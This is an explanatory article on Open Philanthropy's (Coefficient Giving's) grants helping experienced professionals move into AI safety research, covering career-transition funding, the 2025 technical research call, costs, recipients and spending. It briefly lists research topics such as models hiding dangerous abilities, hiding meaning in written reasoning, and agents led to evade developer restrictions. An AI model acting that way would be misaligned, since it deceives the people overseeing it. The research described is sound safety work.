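# Open Philanthropy's grants for mid-career moves into AI safety research

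## The funder and the two ways it pays for a career change

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its biggest grants go to organisations, but it also pays in two ways for people with established careers in other fields to move into AI safety research. Its career development and transition funding (CDTF) programme gives money to individuals who want time to study, explore or retrain. It also funds research projects whose leaders may be new to the subject, most visibly through a call for technical proposals opened in February 2025 with a budget of about $40 million.

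Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from doing things their developers and users do not want, especially things that could lead to a catastrophe. Some run experiments, such as testing whether a model will hide a dangerous ability, or studying its internal activity to find out how it arrives at an answer. Others prove theorems or reason about systems that nobody has built yet. The jobs are at AI companies, universities and independent non-profits, mainly around San Francisco and London, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

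Most people enter AI safety research early in their working lives, through a doctorate or a fellowship. A doctorate takes four to six years, and 80,000 Hours calls it "practically the default" for anyone who wants to lead research, which means proposing projects and managing a team. Research contributors, who carry out the projects, are often software engineers and don't need a doctorate. In a fellowship, a newcomer works on a project under an established researcher, usually for several months. Some experienced people don't need a grant to make the move. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for contributor posts straight away, and has seen exceptionally talented people cross over from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

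### What a mid-career move costs

The most obvious cost of a career change is lost salary. 80,000 Hours puts the 2020 median pay of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area at $222,000. Based on that rather old figure, six months of unpaid study costs about $111,000 before tax. If the move succeeds, the loss may end there, because AI companies and many non-profits pay safety researchers competitively, though universities generally pay less.

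But the move may well fail. Successif, which advises experienced professionals on moving into the field, reports in *Challenges from career transitions* that a single post attracts hundreds of applicants and sometimes over a thousand. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of interviews with people attempting the move and people who hire them, describes a senior professional who went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

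MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* treats the decision as a gamble and works out when it is worth taking. The example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough to live for six months without work. Suppose that suitable jobs come up at a rate of λ a year, and that each application succeeds with probability p. A success makes Alice better off by Δ a year, counting both the change in her pay and the value she places on the good she would do. With a discount rate of ρ, that stream of benefits is worth Δ/ρ today. Searching costs her c a year. The attempt pays when the expected gain from searching exceeds its cost:

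λ × p × Δ/ρ > c, or p > cρ/(λΔ)

If Alice values the work itself very highly, Δ is large and the threshold is low, so she can reasonably make an attempt that will probably fail. Giving up a larger income raises both c and the threshold. This is the main reason the problem is worse for mid-career people than for those starting out, who have less to give up. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats applications as independent of one another. MacKinlay concedes that this overstates Alice's chances, because if she is a poor fit for one post, she is probably a poor fit for the next. She also has no good way to estimate p, because nobody publishes success rates or information about the quality of the competition.

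Some of the cost falls on other people. Alice stops donating while she searches, and if she fails, the causes she supported have lost that money for nothing. In MacKinlay's worked example, one more application costs her only about $690, but for the field as a whole, it would be better for applicants to stop once an extra application adds less than $18,000 of impact. People acting sensibly for themselves could therefore keep applying long after it has stopped doing any good overall.

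People who change careers also lose standing. Successif has held over 400 advising sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals, and reports that people used to being the expert often come to doubt that they have anything to offer. Many feel guilty towards their families, their long-standing teams or their employers. In technical work, people usually become research leads through a doctorate or a period as a contributor, so someone who has run an engineering group for ten years may have to start by carrying out another person's project. Professors cannot easily leave in the middle of a course or before their students finish their degrees.

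*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 25 people, 18 of whom were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, with an average of 15 years of work behind them. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. Only three had obtained a career transition grant or a paid fellowship, and one person who did make the move found such grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside. The sample is small and drawn mostly from people who responded to an earlier article. Many of them came from policy, law, operations or communications, so the interviews are better evidence of the strain of changing careers than of how likely a machine-learning engineer is to succeed.

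A grant lowers c directly. MacKinlay thinks applying is also useful as a low-stakes test before resigning, and advises anyone whom Open Philanthropy turns down for a transition grant not to quit their job. MacKinlay probably reads too much into a refusal, since the terms in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* allow the funder to reject promising applicants simply because they have found equivalent support elsewhere.

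### Who the funder is

In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and sought advice from GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the two sides set up GiveWell Labs to work out where very large sums could do the most good, in any cause and any country. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019. The two organisations are still linked through their boards, as Tuna sits on GiveWell's and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell 2017, since updated).

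Tuna and Moskovitz are still the main donors. When the organisation was renamed on 18 November 2025, it had helped them give away over $4 billion and had been funding AI safety since 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. This was the main reason for the new name. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organisation had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that outsiders saw the two as the same.

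With the renaming, the organisation's programmes became funds that other donors can join, and each fund now presents its own featured grants in place of a central database. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but Coefficient Giving says this did not scale well as it grew. As a result, there is less public information about who has received its career grants.

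Two Open Philanthropy teams matter for a career change into technical research. Both work on global catastrophic risks, meaning threats of severe harm to people worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control.

The Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, directed by Eli Rose, runs CDTF. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 hiring notice, describes the team's work as building the infrastructure and pipelines that bring new talent into the field. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists career support for students and professionals among the things the team funds. The team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do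 the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view, common within it, that the long-run future deserves great weight. The old name helps to explain why CDTF covers much more than machine learning. Engineers apply to the same programme as future biosecurity analysts and law students headed for government.

The Technical AI Safety team, which funds the research itself, ran the 2025 call. At least some of its grantmakers have done such research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a staff listing from the large fellowship programme MATS, shows that Jake Mendel, a programme officer on the team, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

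The organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, projects that the 2026 total will pass $1 billion. Commitments in August 2026 alone came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The $40 million planned for the 2025 call is about a ninth of that year's commitments.

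Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time rather than money. According to its hiring notice, each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. This makes small grants to people changing career harder to justify. Someone must still read the application and judge the person before funding one engineer for six months, and could spend the same hours on a grant a hundred times the size. The funder can also reach established researchers by paying for an institution. It recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

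### Paying a person and paying a project

The terms below come from Coefficient Giving's description of CDTF and from Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The last row is partly inference, because neither document includes a promise of a job or a renewal.

| | Career development and transition funding | The 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An individual at any career stage, in any country | The leader of a research project or organisation; graduate students may apply |
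| What the money covers | Study, an unpaid internship, a sabbatical or a period of exploration | Salaries, computing and other research costs; start-up funds for a new academic laboratory; support for research organisations |
| Typical length | Three months to a year in the funder's examples of experienced applicants; longer for a degree | Half a year to two years for a single project |
| What the applicant must already know | Why the risks matter and how the intended career could reduce them | Enough to propose relevant research, preferably in one of 21 areas; no record in AI safety needed |
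| What happens when the money ends | The person looks for a job, a fellowship or another grant | The project stops or finds new money; a professor still has a post, while someone living on the grant does not |

An engineer at a software company might want to work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, but have a good salary and little free time. Half a year away from the job would help the engineer read, reproduce some published results and find out which teams might want a new member. A project grant suits this poorly, because writing a convincing proposal takes much of the knowledge the engineer would spend those months acquiring. Funding the person rather than a particular project lets the engineer resign first and choose a direction later.

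A biosecurity case from Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) shows how little a career-change grant can require. Chris Bakerlee, a grantmaker, heard from a contact about a master's graduate in Europe with expertise the field needed. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so the graduate could leave a job and change careers. There was no formal application, and Bakerlee's account mentions no research project.

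A professor of statistics is in nearly the opposite position. The university already pays the salary, and the professor knows how to design a study and supervise the people who run it. Leaving would mean giving up the students and the laboratory, which are a large part of what the professor could bring to the field. With a project grant, the professor can hire a researcher, buy computing time and have part of the group work on a safety question. If the question leads nowhere, the group can go back to what it did before. The drawback is that the professor must divide their effort, because the teaching and the older projects continue.

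The two kinds of funding overlap. CDTF will consider a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for a way into the field, and the 2025 call could pay an applicant's own salary, so an engineer with a well-developed idea could have used it to leave a job. Open Philanthropy referred individuals who wanted a career in the field from the call to CDTF. It seems natural to use both in turn, with one grant to find a research question and another to pursue it, but someone who resigns because of the first grant is not guaranteed the second.

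Coefficient Giving reserves neither route for mid-career applicants. Its examples of suitable CDTF applicants range from a final-year undergraduate to a professor, and Open Philanthropy encouraged both experts and people who had "barely thought about" its research topics to respond to the 2025 call. The funder does not define "mid-career". In ordinary use, the term describes someone with several years of professional or research experience after training, which includes both Alice in her mid-thirties and the interviewees with 30 years of experience. That experience can be in any field, and nearly everyone who makes this move is senior in another field and a beginner in AI safety. The funder has published little about the career stage of the people it supports, so counting mid-career recipients requires reading individual biographies and deciding how much experience qualifies.

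## Grants to individuals who are changing career

Open Philanthropy launched CDTF on 31 August 2020 as a programme for people early in their careers, according to *Open Philanthropy*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's online forum. It paid mainly for graduate study, but applicants could also propose other one-off activities that would help their careers, according to *Open Philanthropy’s Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, which announced a later round. A separate scholarship for people entering biosecurity has since become part of CDTF.

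Towards the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) changed the programme's name and scope to "explicitly include later-career individuals", as it explained on the programme page. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We’d Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) described the updates as recent on 19 December 2023, so they had been made by then. Open Philanthropy also stated that CDTF would fund unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration, which it had already been doing. It still expected graduate study to account for a large fraction of the grants, so the programme may well have continued to spend much of its money on people in their twenties, even though a 40-year-old engineer could now apply.

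Hazell's post is the clearest public account of which experienced people the funder hoped to attract, at least in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI). After asking experts what the field lacked, Hazell listed 12 kinds of person. They include a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia or TSMC who could work on reducing risk through the chips themselves, a security specialist who could help prevent the theft of advanced AI systems, an academic who could set up a governance research institute at a leading university, and a person with at least ten years' professional experience who wants to move into policy. Nearly all 12 have established careers, though one is a would-be journalist, the main exception. Only a few would do technical work, and Hazell was describing people worth encouraging rather than people who had received grants.

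### From application to payment

Coefficient Giving asks applicants for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages, academic transcripts if applicable, and answers to a few other questions. Someone considering several similar plans can put them all in one application, and there is no deadline.

The programme's published examples include several proposals that experienced applicants might make. A former senior machine-learning engineer at an AI company wants six months to study and look into careers in reducing AI risk. A management consultant wants three months to work out where their skills would be useful and to apply for jobs. A professor, who could be from any technical subject, wants a sabbatical and could use it to look into AI governance as well as safety. None of the three has a research project or a particular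 post in mind. A software engineer in another example has a more definite plan to spend three months earning certificates for a career in information security.

Coefficient Giving wants evidence that applicants have thought about the move and the good it could do, rather than a project. The plan can be uncertain, or even unlikely to work, as long as they have examined it critically and in reasonable detail. The funder is particularly interested in people who have already engaged deeply with these risks. This preference could count against the people who most need the grant, since someone with a demanding job may be applying because they have had no time to read about them.

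Staff sometimes ask outside advisers for help or hold a brief video interview. They aim to review each proposal within six weeks, and may be able to go faster if an applicant needs an earlier answer. The number of grants is not fixed, so staff judge each proposal against a general standard.

The money also has to make a difference. Equivalent support from elsewhere can rule an applicant out, but not if it comes with significant restrictions, such as teaching duties during a doctorate. The published criteria do not mention savings, which matter a great deal in mid-career. An engineer who can afford six months without pay might make the move anyway, while an equally able colleague with a mortgage and children might not. A grant would probably make more difference if it went to the colleague, but it is hard to tell the two apart from a half-page budget.

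Recipients must report other income, and Open Philanthropy may then change the size or length of the grant. Under its default policy, someone who takes a full-time job before the grant ends returns the money for the remaining time. A paid fellowship or other temporary opportunity pauses the grant, usually for no more than six months in total. Part-time work extends the grant period by a week for every 40 hours worked, but the amount stays the same.

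Open Philanthropy gives the example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study, or $5,000 a month. A recipient who takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months loses half of their study time in each, or one month in total. They can either finish the work in a seventh month or stop on schedule and return $5,000. On the same terms, someone who found a full-time job after four months would return $10,000. The grant therefore works partly as insurance, because people who take longer to find a job keep more of the money.

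The grant probably does not replace a technology salary. The $30,000 in the example is a little over a quarter of what a typical Bay Area software engineer earned in six months in 2020. Coefficient Giving's published terms set no standard amount, so a real grant to a senior engineer could be larger.

### How much the programme has spent

Open Philanthropy lists $6,725,013 in career development and transition grants for 2022 to 2024, in an entry updated in April 2025. That averages about $2.2 million a year, or a little over 1% of the organisation's AI safety commitments in 2024. The budget for the 2025 call was about 18 times that yearly average. The career grants also support work in biosecurity and policy, so the amount going to technical AI safety is smaller.

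The listing may be incomplete. Good Ventures put the total for the same three years at $5,041,645 in October 2024, in *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, and at $6,412,496 a month later. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have approved nearly $1.4 million of these grants in a single month. It probably adds grants to the listing in batches some time after making them, so the April 2025 figure could still be missing some from 2024.

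The older early-career grants also make the total harder to calculate. In February 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.77 million over two years, according to its *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. A year later it recommended another $4.83 million, also over two years, but did not make clear whether the later total includes it. The listed grants up to the end of 2024 therefore come to either $8.5 million or $13.3 million.

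Coefficient Giving has not published a newer total, the number of grants or a breakdown by career stage. The $6.7 million would have supported about 220 people at an average of $30,000 each, or 67 at an average of $100,000, which is plausible if many recipients were doing degrees. Even an exact count of recipients would not show how many were leaving established careers.

Coefficient Giving describes a separate set of 28 grants, mostly outside AI safety, through which it aimed to focus on mid-career and senior professionals. The money went to organisations, including career advisers, fellowships and start-up incubators. The funder judged at least some of the proposals by how many valuable career changes they could bring about for their cost. A comparable figure for CDTF would resolve much of the uncertainty, but the funder has not published one.

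### Four people who received grants

Coefficient Giving offers profiles of four recipients rather than statistics. Alexandra Souly was working on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft when a course convinced her that AI safety was urgent. Her grant let her resign and paid for a summer of preparation and a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and co-wrote StrongREJECT, a test of how easily users can bypass a chatbot's safeguards. She now works at the UK AI Security Institute, where she investigates whether the most advanced models show signs of pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

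Bryce Cai had co-founded a start-up in 2021 to make computational biology tools easier to use. His grant covered living expenses for three to six months while he changed career, and a week's visit to Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Cai planned to work through introductory projects in technical safety, but set the plan aside when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he developed a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins, and SecureBio later hired him full-time.

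Robi Rahman came from chemical engineering. While finishing a master's in data science at Harvard, he used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships, including work on an algorithm that identifies endangered animals. He then tracked trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, and is now on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Cecil Abungu, whose field was constitutional law, received two grants. The first paid for a year of AI governance research at two institutes. The second, in late 2021, supports a doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge. Alongside the doctorate, he works for a programme that trains AI governance researchers in Africa. Coefficient Giving dates the first grant to early 2020, several months before CDTF launched, so either the date is wrong or the funder now counts an earlier grant as part of CDTF.

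All four now work on risks from AI, but the funder chose whom to profile and says nothing about people whose move failed, so the profiles cannot show how often a grant leads to a job. They are also poor evidence about senior people, because none of the four was an established professor and no profile describes a long career in another field. Cai's start-up was about two years old when he began to reconsider his career, and Rahman had spent three years earning money to donate. Two of the four used the money for degrees, which fits the funder's expectation that graduate study would remain a large part of the programme.

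Only Cai and Abungu comment on what they would have done without the money. Cai estimates the move would have taken several months longer. Abungu says he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate. Neither suggests he would have given up on the field. A few extra months of useful work could easily justify a few months of living expenses, but that is a much smaller effect than causing a career change. Souly's grant may have had a larger effect, since it allowed her to leave a salaried job without financial uncertainty, but her profile includes no estimate.

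### Whether a short grant is enough

The length of these grants led to a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Mathieu Putz, then a grantmaker on the team that runs CDTF, mentioned the programme in a conversation about funding young researchers. A critic replied that people should mostly avoid large career changes that depend on Open Philanthropy's money, and should not leave a job for the promise of one year's funding.

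The critic thought that changing career usually takes more than a year, and that funding for a second year might depend on fitting in with the funder's politics or its concern for its reputation. The critic advised anyone planning a substantial move to try to negotiate two or three years of support, or find another funder willing to step in, and to give little weight to staff assurances about future grants.

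Putz answered that CDTF grants are one-off by default, that most recipients seem to understand this, and that staff sometimes warn independent researchers not to expect a renewal. Most grants last less than a year, and the main exceptions are grants for doctorates. Putz guessed that most recipients find paid positions in under a year. Putz has since left, first for the European AI Office and then for the research organisation Forethought.

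The disagreement was partly about different people, since Putz had in mind someone who uses a grant to reach a job, while the critic was worried about someone who would keep needing grants. The critic accepted that short grants are often reasonable, so the remaining dispute is whether there is enough paid work for recipients when their grants end. Putz was well placed to guess but gave no figures, and the guess covers recipients of every age. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes an eight-month hiring process, which would have outlasted a six-month grant.

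The funder's spending on AI has grown several-fold since 2024, so more organisations can probably afford to hire. This weakens the critic's warning about a shortage of jobs, but it does less to reduce the worry about dependence, because many of the new employers rely on the same funder.

Longer grants would help with both problems. *RyanCarey's Shortform* argued for grants of two to five years, mainly to give recipients more security, but also to reduce the time they and their assessors spend on applications. CDTF's refund rule would limit the added cost. Someone with a two-year grant who found a job after eight months would return the other sixteen months' money, so the funder would spend no more than on an eight-month grant. The extra expense would come from people who spent the full two years without finding a job.

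### Joint review with BlueDot Impact

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate CDTF applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety and awards its own career transition grants. It is also a Coefficient Giving grantee; Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists a two-year award of $2,468,511 made in August 2024. The arrangement probably gave Coefficient Giving some of the staff time it lacks, but it did not give applicants a wholly independent second opinion.

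BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* describes an early plan for selective grants to people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their current career. BlueDot has now awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, according to its *Career Transition Grants*. That is not far below the total Open Philanthropy listed for three years of CDTF. Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, and the largest could replace a senior engineer's pay for several months. BlueDot has a separate scheme for smaller requests.

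An application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot Impact originally limited the grants to people in its network, such as those who had taken or taught its courses, but has dropped that condition. Applicants must show what the money would improve, but not that the move would be impossible without it. They also need evidence that they have already begun the move, though BlueDot will consider achievements in another profession too. Recipients send weekly progress updates and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, whereas CDTF accepts applicants from anywhere.

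The greatest difference is in what the money can pay for. BlueDot Impact generally does not fund master's degrees or doctorates, because it thinks most people have more direct ways into the field, and it requires recipients to work on the transition full-time. Souly's master's, Abungu's doctorate and Rahman's part-time study would normally be ineligible. A senior engineer who is ready to resign fits the terms better than any of these three, but a professor who has to keep teaching is ineligible.

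## The 2025 call for technical AI safety research proposals

The 2025 call suited professors better than CDTF did because it funded projects they could run from their existing posts. Open Philanthropy planned to spend the $40 million over five months and was willing to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. Projects had to study large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or produce findings that could plausibly apply to them.

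Open Philanthropy (2025) described the call as partly an experiment to measure researchers' demand for this funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether their project fitted.

### What applying involved

The project's leader first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to reply within two weeks, and asked the applicants they liked for a research plan, timeline and budget, preferably within six weeks. For a small grant, a short video call would probably be enough for staff to decide. Larger grants needed more discussion, but staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. An applicant who kept to this schedule could have a decision about four months after first applying.

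An experienced researcher can write 300 words in an afternoon and loses little if rejected. In MacKinlay's terms, the search takes that afternoon instead of Alice's months without a salary, so even a small chance of success makes it worth trying.

Established researchers from other fields know how to run a project, but may not know which questions in AI safety deserve one. Open Philanthropy tried to fill this gap with a guide to 21 research areas. For each area it described the technical problem, the kind of proposal it wanted, the key papers and some example projects. It advised newcomers to read about the risks first, and then look for an area that matched their expertise. The areas fall into five groups:

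| Group | Areas | Example of the work Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Finding inputs that lead an AI agent to do what its developers clearly tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Testing whether models can hide meaning inside ordinary-looking written reasoning |
| Model transparency | 7 | Monitoring a model's internal activity to catch subtly harmful actions |
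| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the chance of a failure too rare to find by sampling |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | Developing entirely new ways to align AI systems far more capable than people |

Rare failures are one problem that someone could start on without years in the field. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every ten million conversations. A tester who samples a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, but a chatbot that handles a billion conversations will produce it about a hundred times. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to estimate such probabilities from the structure of the model's internal activity, without waiting for the failure to happen. Statisticians already work on rare events in insurance and engineering, so a statistics professor would have much to offer.

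Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A professor whose university already paid the salaries could ask for just computing time or other research expenses, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of these requests faster. It also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories. New professors are choosing a research direction and recruiting their first students, so a grant at that point could influence what a laboratory works on for many years. Only newly appointed professors and people on the faculty job market could apply for this money, so a tenured professor changing direction would have needed an ordinary project grant.

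Open Philanthropy set no minimum level of experience and no target for senior applicants. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics and welcomed graduate students, such as those who needed more computing power for an ambitious project. Newcomers to AI safety could therefore be at any career stage, from doctoral student to head of department. The call's design removed several obstacles for established researchers but did not favour them.

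### What made it harder for established researchers

Universities add a charge to research grants for buildings, administration and other shared expenses. Open Philanthropy limited these indirect costs to 10% of a project's direct costs, while large American universities often charge government funders 50% or more. On a project with $300,000 of direct costs, the university would receive at most $30,000 instead of $150,000 or more. A professor might then have to persuade administrators to accept the lower rate, a problem an independent researcher would not have had. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider paying through university gift offices, which could avoid this because some universities waive the charge on donations.

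The choice of research areas was another limitation. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important work in the field. It marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks, and new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those three. This advice was more helpful to a newcomer who wanted direction than to a senior scientist hoping to contribute an idea the field had missed. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the list but gave it lower priority.

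One of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers thinks the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without Jake Mendel, the programme officer who came from Apollo Research, because the grantmaker knew those subjects much less well. The same grantmaker suspects that the team is neglecting other areas of similar size. An outside critic who had three calls with the organisation argues that most of its grantmakers lack a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, though the critic has a particular view of what those parts are. Both accounts suggest that a researcher from an unfamiliar discipline could have a strong idea and still struggle to find someone able to judge it.

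Applicants also had only about two months before the main deadline of 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for people staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Other late applicants faced a higher bar. A professor who heard about the call at the end of the teaching year would have missed the main round.

### How grantmakers shaped the proposals

Mendel has said that most of the job is trying to get better proposals rather than choosing between those that arrive. This work includes writing calls for proposals, suggesting research topics to promising people, and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious.

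Mendel's main example began when Jason Gross requested $10,000 to pay for computing in an experiment. After several conversations in which Mendel encouraged larger plans, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received a $1 million grant to try to start something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it is supposed to do. They then founded a company, Theorem, which got into the start-up programme Y Combinator and later raised money from investors. According to Mendel, they say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant.

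Gross's case is good evidence that a grantmaker can change what somebody attempts, but weaker evidence that one can recruit newcomers, since Gross was already running an experiment that a safety funder might support. The original request seems to have come a few months before the 2025 call opened, and it was well below the call's usual minimum. Someone who sent in a modest idea in 2025 might have received the same encouragement, but only if a staff member had time for several conversations.

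There is less evidence that the funder approached senior researchers directly. Mendel mentions pitching ideas to promising researchers but does not describe how experienced they were. *Coefficient Giving*, a MATS fellowship listing, includes talking to potential grantees about neglected work among the tasks a junior grantmaker might take on, but it also does not mention seniority. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any account of promoting the call through talks, emails to professors or events at machine-learning conferences. It may have promoted the call in these ways privately, as other organisations do contact researchers like this. Arkose, for example, has emailed researchers who had published conference papers.

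The grantmaker who praised Mendel's knowledge also says that Mendel funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If true, this is the team's most important result for anyone interested in career changes. But the grantmaker is Mendel's colleague, made the claim while the team was trying to recruit more grantmakers, and gives no names or exact numbers. The claim also covers Mendel's grants in general, so it does not show how many of these researchers came through the 2025 call or how many were in mid-career.

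### Spending and awards

The Technical AI Safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024. At the start of November 2025, the team expected to pass $130 million for the year, according to Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Mendel soon afterwards put the figure at over $140 million, and MATS later listed more than $150 million. Much of this was separate from the call, because the team also gives general support to research organisations such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research. The $40 million planned for the call would be a little over a quarter of the total.

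The team had only three grantmakers, which works out at nearly $50 million each in 2025. Open Philanthropy said this forced it to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. The 300-word first application probably made the problem worse, since it saves applicants time and encourages more people to apply, but staff still don't have time to investigate every good idea.

Open Philanthropy reported "substantial interest" from researchers but has not published how many applications it received, how many awards it made or what share of them went to people new to safety. If the average grant had been $412,500, the size of one university award, $40 million would have paid for about 97 projects. The real number could be very different, because the call allowed grants a hundred times as large as the smallest ones. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an independent guide to funders, counted 226 grants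 in the funder's public listings for 2025, but that figure covers much more than the technical call.

The $412,500 went to Pascal Poupart at the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton University. They have two years to make systems of cooperating AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). With their doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, they will collect examples of safe and unsafe behaviour and use them to train the model that coordinates the other agents. They want this model to learn unwritten rules, such as when a request could expose private information.

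The university did not name the 2025 call when it announced the award in December 2025, but the award's size, length and timing all fit. The amount is also exactly $375,000 plus 10%, so the universities may well have accepted the limit on indirect costs. The university did not say whether either professor had worked on AI safety before, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the grant brought them into the field or helped them continue.

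The evidence is clearer for Huan Sun, an associate professor at Ohio State University, who won two grants that the university's data analytics institute, TDAI (2025), explicitly attributed to the call. One is for studying how agents that operate a computer can act against a user's intentions even when nobody is trying to trick them. The other is for studying the limits of transformers, the design behind most language models. These limits include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to work out that B is A.

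Sun was already working on AI safety, so Open Philanthropy's funding did not bring Sun into the field. *Huan Sun*, published by the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, lists earlier projects on attacks against language models and web-browsing agents. Schmidt Sciences had also chosen Sun for its $10 million safety programme by June 2025 (TDAI, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025), three months before TDAI announced the Open Philanthropy grants. The new money may have allowed Sun's group to do more work or take up new questions.

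Better figures on demand come from the Alignment Project, a similar programme that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and made 60 awards, so at most 7.5% of all applicants and about 59% of those invited were successful. If the 2025 call had attracted 800 applications, a team of three would have had about 270 each to read, alongside their other grants.

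The Alignment Project's open call also attracted some eminent academics from well outside machine learning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economics professors, will apply research on incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. UK AISI does not give the share of applicants who were new to safety, and some winners already worked on it, such as LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safe AI.

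### Larger grants in 2026

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had not reopened the technical call by July 2026. Its November 2025 advertisement had suggested that with more staff it might reopen the call regularly or even keep it open permanently. Since then, it has put more effort into finding people to lead new projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post, one of its team leaders explained that the funder had not received good applications to fill some important gaps. Finding a founder and helping to set up an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals, so the funder closed a call to make room for this work. The post does not name the call, which may have belonged to a different team.

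The largest of the new grants went to Resolution, a non-profit that wants stronger reasons to believe an AI system is safe before anyone builds it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on the whole 2025 call. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

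Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was already senior in AI safety. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI and DeepMind he had helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Daniel Murfet, another founder, made a mid-career move before this grant, giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently intend to take on people who need substantial mentoring. Some of these posts could suit engineers or theorists from other fields, and the pay is well above the usual level at universities and non-profits, so the grant may indirectly help experienced people move into AI safety.

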